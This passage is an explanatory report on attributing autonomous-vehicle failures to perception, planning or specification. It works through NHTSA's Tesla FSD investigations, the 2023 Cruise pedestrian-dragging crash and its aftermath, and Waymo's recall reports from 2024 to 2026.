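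Tesla acted to fix the problem at the Joppa intersection, but NHTSA did not say what Tesla changed. If Tesla corrected a map entry, the same weakness could remain wherever another map entry is wrong. A change to how FSD matches lights to lanes would have a much wider effect.

Tesla was slow to supply the evidence. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) reports that in January Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, most of them probably irrelevant results from a keyword search. Tesla expected to analyse about ten incidents a week. In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until April 17 to finish submitting the crash timelines. Tesla would provide a written narrative for any incident without the agreed data, so NHTSA may have to rely on Tesla's description of what the software did in some crashes. As of early December 2026, the investigation still appears to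 be at the preliminary stage, with no recall.

### When the car learns to roll through a stop sign

The table of red-light failures assumes that FSD reads the light and then plans a response. In end-to-end driving, however, one neural network takes in camera images and produces the car's path or its steering and pedal commands, without engineers writing the steps in between. Tesla brought this approach to city streets with version 12 of FSD in 2024. PE25012 covers every version, so some of the reports may involve cars running older software with more hand-written rules.

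Engineers can train such a network by imitation, using recordings of people driving. A simple version adjusts the network to make this number as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is what the cameras recorded in example i, yᵢ is what the human driver did, and f(xᵢ; θ) is what the network would have done. N is the number of examples, and θ is the set of numbers in the network that training adjusts. The network's score gets worse the more its action differs from the human's, whether or not the human was obeying the law.

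In an invented example, engineers train a network on 100 recordings of drivers at an empty all-way stop, where 70 drivers roll through at 3 mph and 30 stop. If nothing in the images distinguishes the two groups, the network minimises its average squared error by crossing at the average speed, 2.1 mph. That error is 1.89, compared with 6.3 if it always stopped. A training method that favours the most common behaviour would have the car cross at 3 mph. With either method, the car learns to make a rolling stop even though no engineer programmed it to.

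In a learned system, the specification is spread across the choice of recordings, the training formula, any later training with rewards, and whatever hand-written checks remain. An investigator could inspect the network's internal numbers, but no single number stands for "roll through if the road is clear". Unlike the rolling-stop feature, the system would have no list of seven conditions to read and no setting to switch off, and its engineers might never have discussed stop signs.

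This also makes ISO's categories harder to apply. If Tesla intended its cars to stop fully, a network that rolls through falls short of the intended behaviour, which is a performance insufficiency. If Tesla intended them to drive like the people in the recordings, the network worked as intended and the specification was wrong. The car behaves the same way in both cases, so an investigator would need to know what goal Tesla wrote down before training and whether it tested for that goal.

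The counterfactual test is also harder to run on an end-to-end planner. Investigators cannot simply give the planner a perfect list of objects, because the network may not use one. The network can have an extra output that draws traffic lights on the screen, but the part that chooses the path may rely on different information. A red light on the display would therefore be weaker evidence that the planner had that information than it is in a system built in stages.

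The company can still run some tests:

- Replay the recording with the red light made larger or brighter. If the car now stops, it probably had trouble detecting the light.
- Compare the violation with the training examples. People often roll through empty stop signs, so a car that does this may be copying them. They rarely drive into oncoming traffic, so imitation is a less likely explanation for that.
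- Retrain the network without the rolling stops. This comes closest to changing one part of a conventional system, but it is expensive and may alter other behaviour too.

NHTSA has not said whether human habits explain any of the red-light reports. A company could add a rule that overrides the network at every stop sign. Investigators would then again have a line of code to examine, but only for stop signs.

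### Crashes in glare and dust

Another NHTSA investigation, PE24031, examines how FSD behaves when its cameras' view is impaired. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. It had identified nine crashes, including a fatal one on November 28, 2023, by the time it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026.

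NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which FSD either did not recognise that common conditions such as glare had impaired its cameras or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Failing to detect a vehicle is a perception failure, but NHTSA defined the alleged defect as the failure to detect the degraded view and warn the driver. That makes sense for driver assistance, because the driver is supposed to take over when the cameras fail, and a driver who can see the road well enough may not realise that the cameras cannot. Similarly, Uber's car in Tempe gave its operator no alert when its software first detected the emergency.

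Tesla started developing an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The result of this counterfactual test is weak, because Tesla did not claim the update would have prevented those three crashes, and the analysis gives no sign that it would have changed the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and it expressed concern about both the original and the updated software.

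The engineering analysis, EA26002, covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA planned to examine six more incidents that might be related.

In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). They give a good idea of what investigators need when they cannot read a learned system's rules. For two versions of the detection software, NHTSA asked for:

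- the number of training and test examples, and how many showed fog, glare or airborne dust
- how often the software detected a problem correctly, missed one or raised a false alarm
- the threshold at which it decided that visibility was too poor
- ten randomly selected examples of each condition that should trigger it

These answers could help separate a performance insufficiency from a bad specification. If the software missed glare despite thousands of examples in its training set, it probably could not do the task well enough, whereas a training set with almost no examples would mean the engineers had effectively left glare out of the specification. A threshold set too high would mean that the software had detected the problem but was configured not to report it.

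NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the software miss more real hazards. Uber had faced the same trade-off when it held back emergency braking. NHTSA also asked why, in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

NHTSA also asked about Tesla's decision to rely on cameras. Tesla had given the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considered relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA requested the related emails, test records and safety assessments. The document is not public, and its title does not prove that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. But if Tesla knew that cameras alone would miss vehicles in glare and removed radar without an adequate safeguard, the crashes would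 involve a flawed design decision as well as a technical limit.

Tesla has said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether the technique would have improved detection. The agency also asked whether public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" matched what Tesla had designed the system to do.

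NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. As of early December 2026, the engineering analysis appears to still be open, with no recall.

### What outsiders can learn from redacted reports

NHTSA can demand crash data from Tesla, but the public sees much less, because Tesla can ask the agency to keep the most informative fields of its crash reports confidential.

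The effect is clear in two fatal crashes reported in 2026. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged. A month later, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported a death on Route 55 in a crash for which the data was redacted. Neither headline specified whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance.

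Attribution of the stop-sign crash could depend on whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD. Autopilot's basic functions keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but do not stop it at stop signs. A car using only those functions would have run the sign because stopping was not part of its specification, whereas FSD is supposed to stop. An outsider needs to know which system was on before asking whether it detected the sign.

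Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raised the same concern about redacted federal records in November. A system that was engaged during a crash also did not necessarily cause it. After a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a woman in June 2026, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. The Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that this pointed away from the software. Without the pedal data, the crash could easily have looked like an automation failure.

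Even NHTSA lacks some of the evidence. A severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, and the company's automated reporting system then receives nothing, according to a 2026 letter from US senators published by Senator Markey's office. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports, which the company blamed on a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed. In the visibility investigation, Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes that Tesla may have under-reported crashes as a result, so the count of nine may be too low.

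## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She suffered serious injuries.

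More is publicly known about this crash than about the Tesla crashes whose data were redacted, because Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators about it. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the explanation must lie in what the system was capable of or what Cruise had designed it to do.

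### Four phases in twelve seconds

The table below gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit the woman. Most of the figures are Exponent's. The two earliest speeds come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) by Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who read them off Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds | Car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
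| −5.3 | 13.5 | She left the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 | She paused in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | Cruise's software began to lose track of her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She landed in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The car began to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The car hit her |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel ran over her |
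| 1.78 | 0 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | 0 | The car began to pull over |
| 5.8 | – | The software detected a problem with the wheels and began to stop the car |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stopped for good |

The Nissan's driver and the pedestrian were responsible for their collision. San Francisco police cited both and found the driver, who fled, "most at fault". Cruise's software had tracked the Nissan and the pedestrian correctly, and almost two seconds before they collided, its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But it compared each path only with the Cruise car's own route and did not check whether the two might hit each other.

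The second phase, the Cruise car's impact with the woman, is harder to attribute. Exponent concluded that the Nissan caused it by throwing her into the Cruise car's path, and listed the software's failure to anticipate this as a contributing factor. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and the car had to request braking by that moment to avoid touching her. It could have done so only if the software recognised her instantly, though Koopman takes the timing to mean that the car had enough time to avoid her.

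The case against the software is stronger if the counterfactual test starts earlier, when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Based on the published speeds, the Cruise car was then roughly 75 feet from the point where it would hit her, and Exponent's figures imply that it needed about 21.5 feet to stop. It would have stopped more than 50 feet short if it had braked at once, and about 30 feet short if it had braked a second later. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Cruise blacked out part of the stopping-distance analysis, so outsiders cannot check how Exponent reached that view.

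Exponent also compared the car with a human driver, who typically takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and would have needed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. A human driver would therefore probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman objects that Exponent's standard keeps changing, from a highly capable robot to an immature one to an ordinary human. The objection is fair, since quick reactions are one of the main advantages that companies claim for these cars. But someone also has to decide that the car should brake for a collision in the next lane. Cruise employees called the idea of predicting such an event an "insane hypothetical", which suggests that nobody had made that decision.

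Koopman also criticises how the car approached the crosswalk. Its speed more than doubled during the 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. He thinks this may have broken California law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the person's safety. The prediction was correct and the law's wording is open to interpretation, but a slower approach would have given the car more time to respond to what followed.

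The car's first stop was mostly a success. The software last classified the pedestrian correctly 0.3 seconds before impact, but it still detected something ahead and braked. Most of the hard braking came after the impact. If the car had then stayed stopped, the Nissan's driver would have borne most of the blame for her injuries.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over. The choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car had hit it and how severe the collision seemed. The purpose of pulling over was to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. Exponent's account of how the software chose wrongly has four steps:

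1. The car detected an impact. To determine which side had been hit, the software looked up where it had been tracking objects just before.
2. The woman was so low and so close to the front of the car that the lidars could barely detect her. They had a view only of one raised leg, bent outward toward the next lane.
3. The resulting track put her beside the car. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which it treated as less severe, and chose an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop.
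4. The car was already in the outermost lane and should not have needed to move. But Cruise's map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the car's position and drove on.

Cruise's software treated everything it hit, except vehicles and other large objects, as a vulnerable road user, so recognising her as a pedestrian would have made no difference at this stage. In Tempe, Uber's software had mispredicted Elaine Herzberg's path because it kept changing how it classified her. Cruise's software responded as if it had hit a person but got the person's location wrong.

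Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause of the pullover and the map error a contributing factor. By its own description, however, correcting either one should have kept the car still:

| Impact recorded as | Lane edge on the map | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Right or wrong | Emergency stop, and the car stays |
| Side | Right | The car is already in the outermost lane and stays |
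| Side | Wrong | The car pulls forward |

This is close to what ISO calls a multiple-point functional insufficiency, in which separate weaknesses cause harm only together. Exponent's ranking probably reflects the order of the errors, since the software checked the lane edge only after selecting the pullover manoeuvre.

The car stopped because its software interpreted a difference in wheel speed as a malfunction. The pedestrian was physically resisting the car's motion, and one wheel had begun to turn at a different rate from the others. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. Without the apparent malfunction, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to Quinn Emanuel's findings.

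### Two readings of the pullover

On one reading, perception failed and the rule for pulling over was sound. Cruise had designed the car to stay put after hitting a pedestrian head-on, and it would have done so if the software had located her correctly. Moving also makes sense after some collisions, because another vehicle can hit a car stopped in traffic, and stranded Cruise cars had already blocked streets and emergency crews in San Francisco. Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way.

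On the other reading, the rule was wrong because it let a car that had just hit someone move before establishing where that person was. The best evidence for this is the software's own record. Even if the impact had been on the side, as the software wrongly recorded, the car would still have hit something that the software treated as a person, lost track of it, and driven off 0.05 seconds after stopping. Someone struck by the side of a car can fall under its wheels, so the rule was unsafe even in that case.

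The error was also foreseeable. Cruise knew where its lidars were mounted and which areas the car's body hid from them, yet the car's response to a collision depended on tracking objects in one of those areas.

Koopman argues that a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. He thinks it should at least wait briefly for remote assistance. That wait could have been very short, because Cruise's remote operators in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the pedestrian. In notes from Cruise's interviews, one operator recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps".

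Exponent came close to the second reading when it wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. But it did not conclude that Cruise should have required the same of its software. Its remit excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and technology, and it had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of the design. The root cause it identified explains why the software selected the pullover, but does not settle whether the pullover should have been available.

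Both counterfactual tests succeed here, since accurate perception would have prevented the dragging and so would a rule to stay still. The rule matters more because a car will sometimes fail to detect a person pressed against its bumper or trapped beneath it, and a rule designed for such failures would still protect that person. A stricter rule might also leave a car blocking a lane after it hit a traffic cone, because Cruise's software treated small unidentified objects as people, but a remote operator could usually get the car moving again quickly.

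### What the recall fixed

Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) located the defect in the "Collision Detection Subsystem" and marked the cause as "not reported". The report states that the defect could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, but it doesn't explain why the software responded badly to such a collision.

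As a remedy, Cruise updated the same subsystem and wrote that an updated car would have remained stationary on October 2. This is limited evidence about the cause, because the subsystem both detected collisions and chose the response. Cruise could have improved how it located people, changed the rule for pulling over, or done both, and any of these could have kept the car stationary in a replay of the crash. A more informative test would simulate a side impact with a pedestrian whom the car then loses track of. If the updated car stayed put, Cruise had changed the rule, whereas if it pulled over, Cruise had probably only improved perception.

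The recall's wording favours the first reading. Cruise described the defect as pulling over when that was "not the desired post-collision response", as though the design had been right and the software had departed from it. The filing does not mention the map error. Cruise acknowledged that error in a later blog post and said it had updated the software to address "the underlying issues".

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a longer version of the filing, estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have from about one such collision every two years to nearly five a year. The day after the crash, Cruise's chief executive had called it an "extremely rare event" when deciding to keep the cars running.

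### A law firm and an engineering firm

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel on October 25, the day after California suspended Cruise's permits. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents to find out who knew about the dragging, when they knew, and what they told officials. The lawyers left the safety of the cars to engineers. Exponent examined the engineering of this crash, but not Cruise's wider safety systems and culture. Neither firm was asked who had approved a car that could drive away after hitting a person, or what risks the approvers had considered. In Tempe, by contrast, the NTSB had examined Uber's software, its operator and its safety management together.

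Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on October 3. The employees who gave those briefings did not mention the dragging. They planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in several meetings.

Officials gave a harsher account. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video shown to the department ended at the car's first stop. Quinn Emanuel believed that Cruise had at least tried to play the whole recording, but forensic work could not establish which version the DMV saw. In a declaration filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2023), a staff member recalled a Cruise employee saying that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. Journalists saw a version of the video that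 ended before the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

Viewers whose copy of the video ended at the first stop saw a reckless human driver and a Cruise car that braked, but not the dragging that followed, the failure for which Cruise was most clearly responsible. The DMV did not receive the full recording until October 13.

NHTSA had the full video within hours, but Cruise's one-day and ten-day crash reports both omitted the dragging, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024. NHTSA's form asks for "post-crash details", yet Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report a month after the crash. Someone relying on those first two reports would have had no reason to ask about the pullover.

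The redactions hide passages that could have shown whether Cruise had considered the risk of moving after hitting a person. Cruise blacked out three tables, including their titles, in Exponent's section on how the car responds to collisions. The public version also omits what Exponent found when it reviewed Cruise's justification for where its cars could pull over. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that Cruise concealed even the number of cameras on the car. He also notes that Quinn Emanuel reported nothing about GM's internal discussions, although GM had urged Cruise to disclose the dragging to NHTSA.

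Koopman recommends assuming that both investigations present Cruise as favourably as possible, but Exponent's analysis is more trustworthy than that suggests. Exponent published timings that outsiders can use to challenge its conclusions, and it acknowledged that a human driver would have behaved differently after the impact. Quinn Emanuel's investigation is weaker because its lawyers interviewed neither regulators nor the two remote operators quoted in Cruise's notes. They learned of the operators only after mass layoffs in December, and then one declined to speak to them and the other did not reply.

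A later admission by Cruise also casts doubt on Quinn Emanuel's main finding on intent. In January 2024, the law firm wrote that the evidence did not establish that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators. That November, Cruise admitted to a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise made the admission in a negotiated agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions, so no court tested the evidence.

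### Penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, as announced in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The department's grounds were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. On safety, it cited the pullover as a sign that the cars might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. It did not specify whether perception or the rule was responsible. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere.

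All the fines were for what Cruise had told officials. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise paid the CPUC $112,500, the maximum available, for withholding information for 15 days. NHTSA's penalty was $1.5 million, and the federal criminal fine was $500,000. NHTSA also required reports every 90 days on Cruise's mileage, software updates, known traffic violations and safety benchmarks.

The chief executive resigned, other senior staff left, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and resources needed to expand it. GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*.

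NHTSA had opened its own investigation two weeks after the crash to assess whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. Cruise gave it 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved collisions, three of them with injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person. NHTSA closed the case because Cruise had recalled the software and no longer had automated cars on public roads (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The recall covered only what the cars did after a collision, and NHTSA made no finding on whether they had been cautious enough beforehand.

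## Waymo's recall reports, 2024 to 2026: a tow truck, a pole, a flood and closed freeways

Cruise marked the cause of its defect "not reported". Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did the same or left the field empty in five recall reports filed between February 2024 and July 2026. Each report still briefly describes what went wrong, and sometimes that description is enough to support attributing the failure to perception, planning or specification.

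| Recall | What the car sensed | What it did | What the remedy changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24E-013 (2024) | A pickup truck under tow, at an angle | Mispredicted its path and hit it | Software, with no details |
| 24E-049 (2024) | A utility pole, with a low "damage score" | Hit it while pulling over | Software and map |
| 25E-034 (2025) | Chains and gates, perhaps not accurately | Hit them | Software, with no details |
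| 26E-026 (2026) | Water that might be too deep to cross | Slowed down but kept going | Where and when the cars may drive |
| 26E-035 (2026) | Possibly the cones, but not the ramp closure signs | Drove into freeway construction zones | Recognition, priorities, speed and operating procedures |

The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts one more recall in this period, for cars that drove off while a school bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers that recall.

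### A pickup truck towed backwards

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared center turn lane. The pickup's front wheels were turned to one side, so it trailed at an angle, partly in the next lane. A Waymo car in that lane came up behind the pickup and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds, and neither injured anyone.

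In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo wrote that its software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". In its blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo dropped the "may" and attributed the error to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the truck it was towing.

The second collision is good evidence for this. Two cars making the same mistake with the same pickup suggests a weakness in the software they shared, whereas a single car might have had a dirty sensor or unlucky timing.

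But Waymo did not explain why the prediction was wrong. Its engineers may have written in an assumption that a towed vehicle follows its tow truck, which would be an insufficiency of specification. Or a learned prediction model may have handled unusual tows badly, which would be a performance insufficiency. A more cautious planner might also have prevented the collisions by leaving room for the prediction to be wrong, since the pickup was already partly in the car's lane.

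The remedy does not help in choosing between these, because Waymo describes the change in its report only as software "containing the remedy". Waymo updated all 444 affected systems between December 20 and January 12.

### A damage score for a utility pole

On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions for a collision of this kind, all of which had to be true:

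1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo did not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how bad it would be to hit the object. A self-driving car needs something like this because it should brake for a person but not for a drifting plastic bag. The score is a strange thing for perception to produce, though, because engineers can't fully check it against a recording, as they can an object's position. It depends partly on facts, such as wood being harder than plastic, and partly on a judgement of how much a collision matters, which is normally part of a planner's cost function.

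An invented example shows how a car can hit a pole that it has located perfectly. The car can finish pulling over along a path that runs through the pole, or it can stop short and block part of the alley. Stopping short costs 12. The cost of continuing is:

J = 2 + 1,000 × p × d

Here 2 is the cost of the manoeuvre itself, p is the probability of hitting the pole and d is the pole's damage score, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (severe). The car has the pole's exact position, so p is 1. If the map shows a hard road edge in front of the pole, crossing that edge adds another 500.

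| Situation | Cost of continuing | Cost of stopping short | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage score 0.9 | 902 | 12 | Stops short |
| Damage score 0.005 | 7 | 12 | Hits the pole |
| Damage score 0.005, with a road edge on the map | 507 | 12 | Stops short |

Without the road edge, the car drives into the pole whenever the score is below 0.01. The formula is reasonable, since a score of 0.005 would be about right for a plastic bag, which the car should drive through.

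Perfect perception would have prevented this invented collision if perception includes the damage score, but not if it only means finding the pole and knowing where it is, since the car had already done that. Two engineers could therefore agree on every fact about the crash and still label it differently because they define perception differently.

To classify the failure, investigators would need to know why the score was low. The software may have mistaken the pole for something soft, which would be a failure to recognise it. Or it may have recognised the pole and applied a value that was too low for poles, which a better detector would not have corrected. Waymo did not report which of these happened in Phoenix.

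The map also makes the failure harder to classify. Waymo wrote that its mapping work would ensure the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles by including a hard road edge. This implies that the old map did not meet Waymo's own specifications. If so, the missing edge was closer to an ordinary fault than to either of ISO's two insufficiencies.

Waymo changed both the software and the map in all 672 affected systems. According to Waymo's list of conditions, correcting the map alone would have been enough to protect this pole. But the cars would still have relied on the damage score at any other pole where the map had the same error, so the software update was probably the more important repair.

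### Sixteen collisions with gates and chains

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo on May 13, 2024, partly because the company's cars had been hitting gates and chains. The agency soon cited seven such collisions, the earliest in December 2022. Waymo later told it about nine more, the last on December 11, 2024. None of the sixteen caused an injury.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed all the collisions to how the software had detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". This hardly narrows down the cause, since it covers perception and almost everything after it.

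The "or" may still be accurate, because sixteen collisions over two years need not share a cause. A chain across a driveway is thin and easy for sensors to miss. A gate is much larger, and a car that hits one may have detected it but misjudged whether it was open. Waymo could have made the sentence much more useful by reporting how many collisions each alternative explained.

Waymo began releasing the final software update on November 7, 2024, and every car had it by December 26. The company wrote that this version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gave no rate. The last known collision happened during the rollout, and Waymo did not say whether that car already had the update. If it did, the collision would be a reason to doubt the repair.

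Waymo filed the report in May 2025, six months after the release. Its engineers had been working on the problem since before NHTSA's investigation began, so a lack of time does not explain the vague wording.

### The car that detected the flood

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), writing that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane.

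This is the strongest evidence in the five reports that the main failure came after detection. The car had detected the water, so a better detector for standing water would not have been enough. A sensor that could measure depth might have helped, since the software had identified the lane only as "potentially untraversable". But cars often have to act on uncertain information, and the specification should define what they do about water of unknown depth. The specification was wrong if Waymo's engineers had decided that slowing down was adequate, but if they had intended the car to stop, the planner failed to make it stop.

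Waymo did not explain why the problem was limited to faster roads. Its engineers may have accepted a compromise because a car that stops in fast traffic risks being hit from behind. Uber had a similar reason for limiting its car's braking in Tempe.

On the day of the incident, without waiting for new software, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, which it calls the "approved scope of operation". It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. A company spokesperson told ABC7 News (*Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, 2026) that this included limiting access to places where flash floods might occur.

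A restriction like this is quick because nobody has to find out why the car failed. Investigators learn little about the cause from its success, because keeping the cars away from floods prevents the incident whether the weakness is in detection, planning or the rule for responding to water. The restriction also changes the specification, which includes the operational design domain, even if the original failure was technical.

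The car's safety then depends on how well Waymo can predict where flooding will happen. Unless Waymo has also changed the software, a car that meets deep water somewhere unexpected may respond as the first one did. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

### Wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone

Waymo started offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to The Next Web. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. Then, on May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

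Waymo reported that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the signs, which is a perception failure. But the closures were planned, so Waymo could also have prevented the incidents by learning about the closures in advance and routing the cars elsewhere.

Waymo gave two possible causes for the Bay Area incidents. In the amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on July 2, it wrote that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone.

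A car with the wrong priorities may detect that the lane is closed and enter it anyway, because its planner ranks another hazard as worse. If the car fails to recognise the zone, its priorities may be sound, but it lacks the information needed to apply them.

The phrase "and/or" could mean either cause alone, both together, or a different explanation for each car. Waymo could tell the causes apart by checking whether each car's software had identified the closed lane before the car entered it. The company had stopped freeway driving until it could identify "the root causes", and it began to resume freeway driving on June 25. If it had identified the causes by then, it did not share them in the July report, which repeats the "and/or" from the June 17 version.

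The July report does give a much better description of the remedy. In June, Waymo had promised software improvements to keep its cars out of construction zones and to detect when a car was inside one, along with extra operating procedures. The later version lists three changes to how the cars drive:

- The software recognises construction zones better.
- It gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards.
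- It slows the car down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

The first two changes address the two causes, and the third makes the car less dangerous even if those two fail. Waymo also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones, changed how it identifies planned closures and made more remote assistance available. Like Uber after Tempe, it made several repairs at once, so a drop in incidents would not have shown which repair mattered.

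### More closed lanes in November

The repairs were not enough. Waymo counted eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions. Three cars had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco, and Rivers writes that it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

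Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported that Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market. On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall, 26E-086, covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from these events. For now, Waymo has again responded by narrowing the operational design domain.

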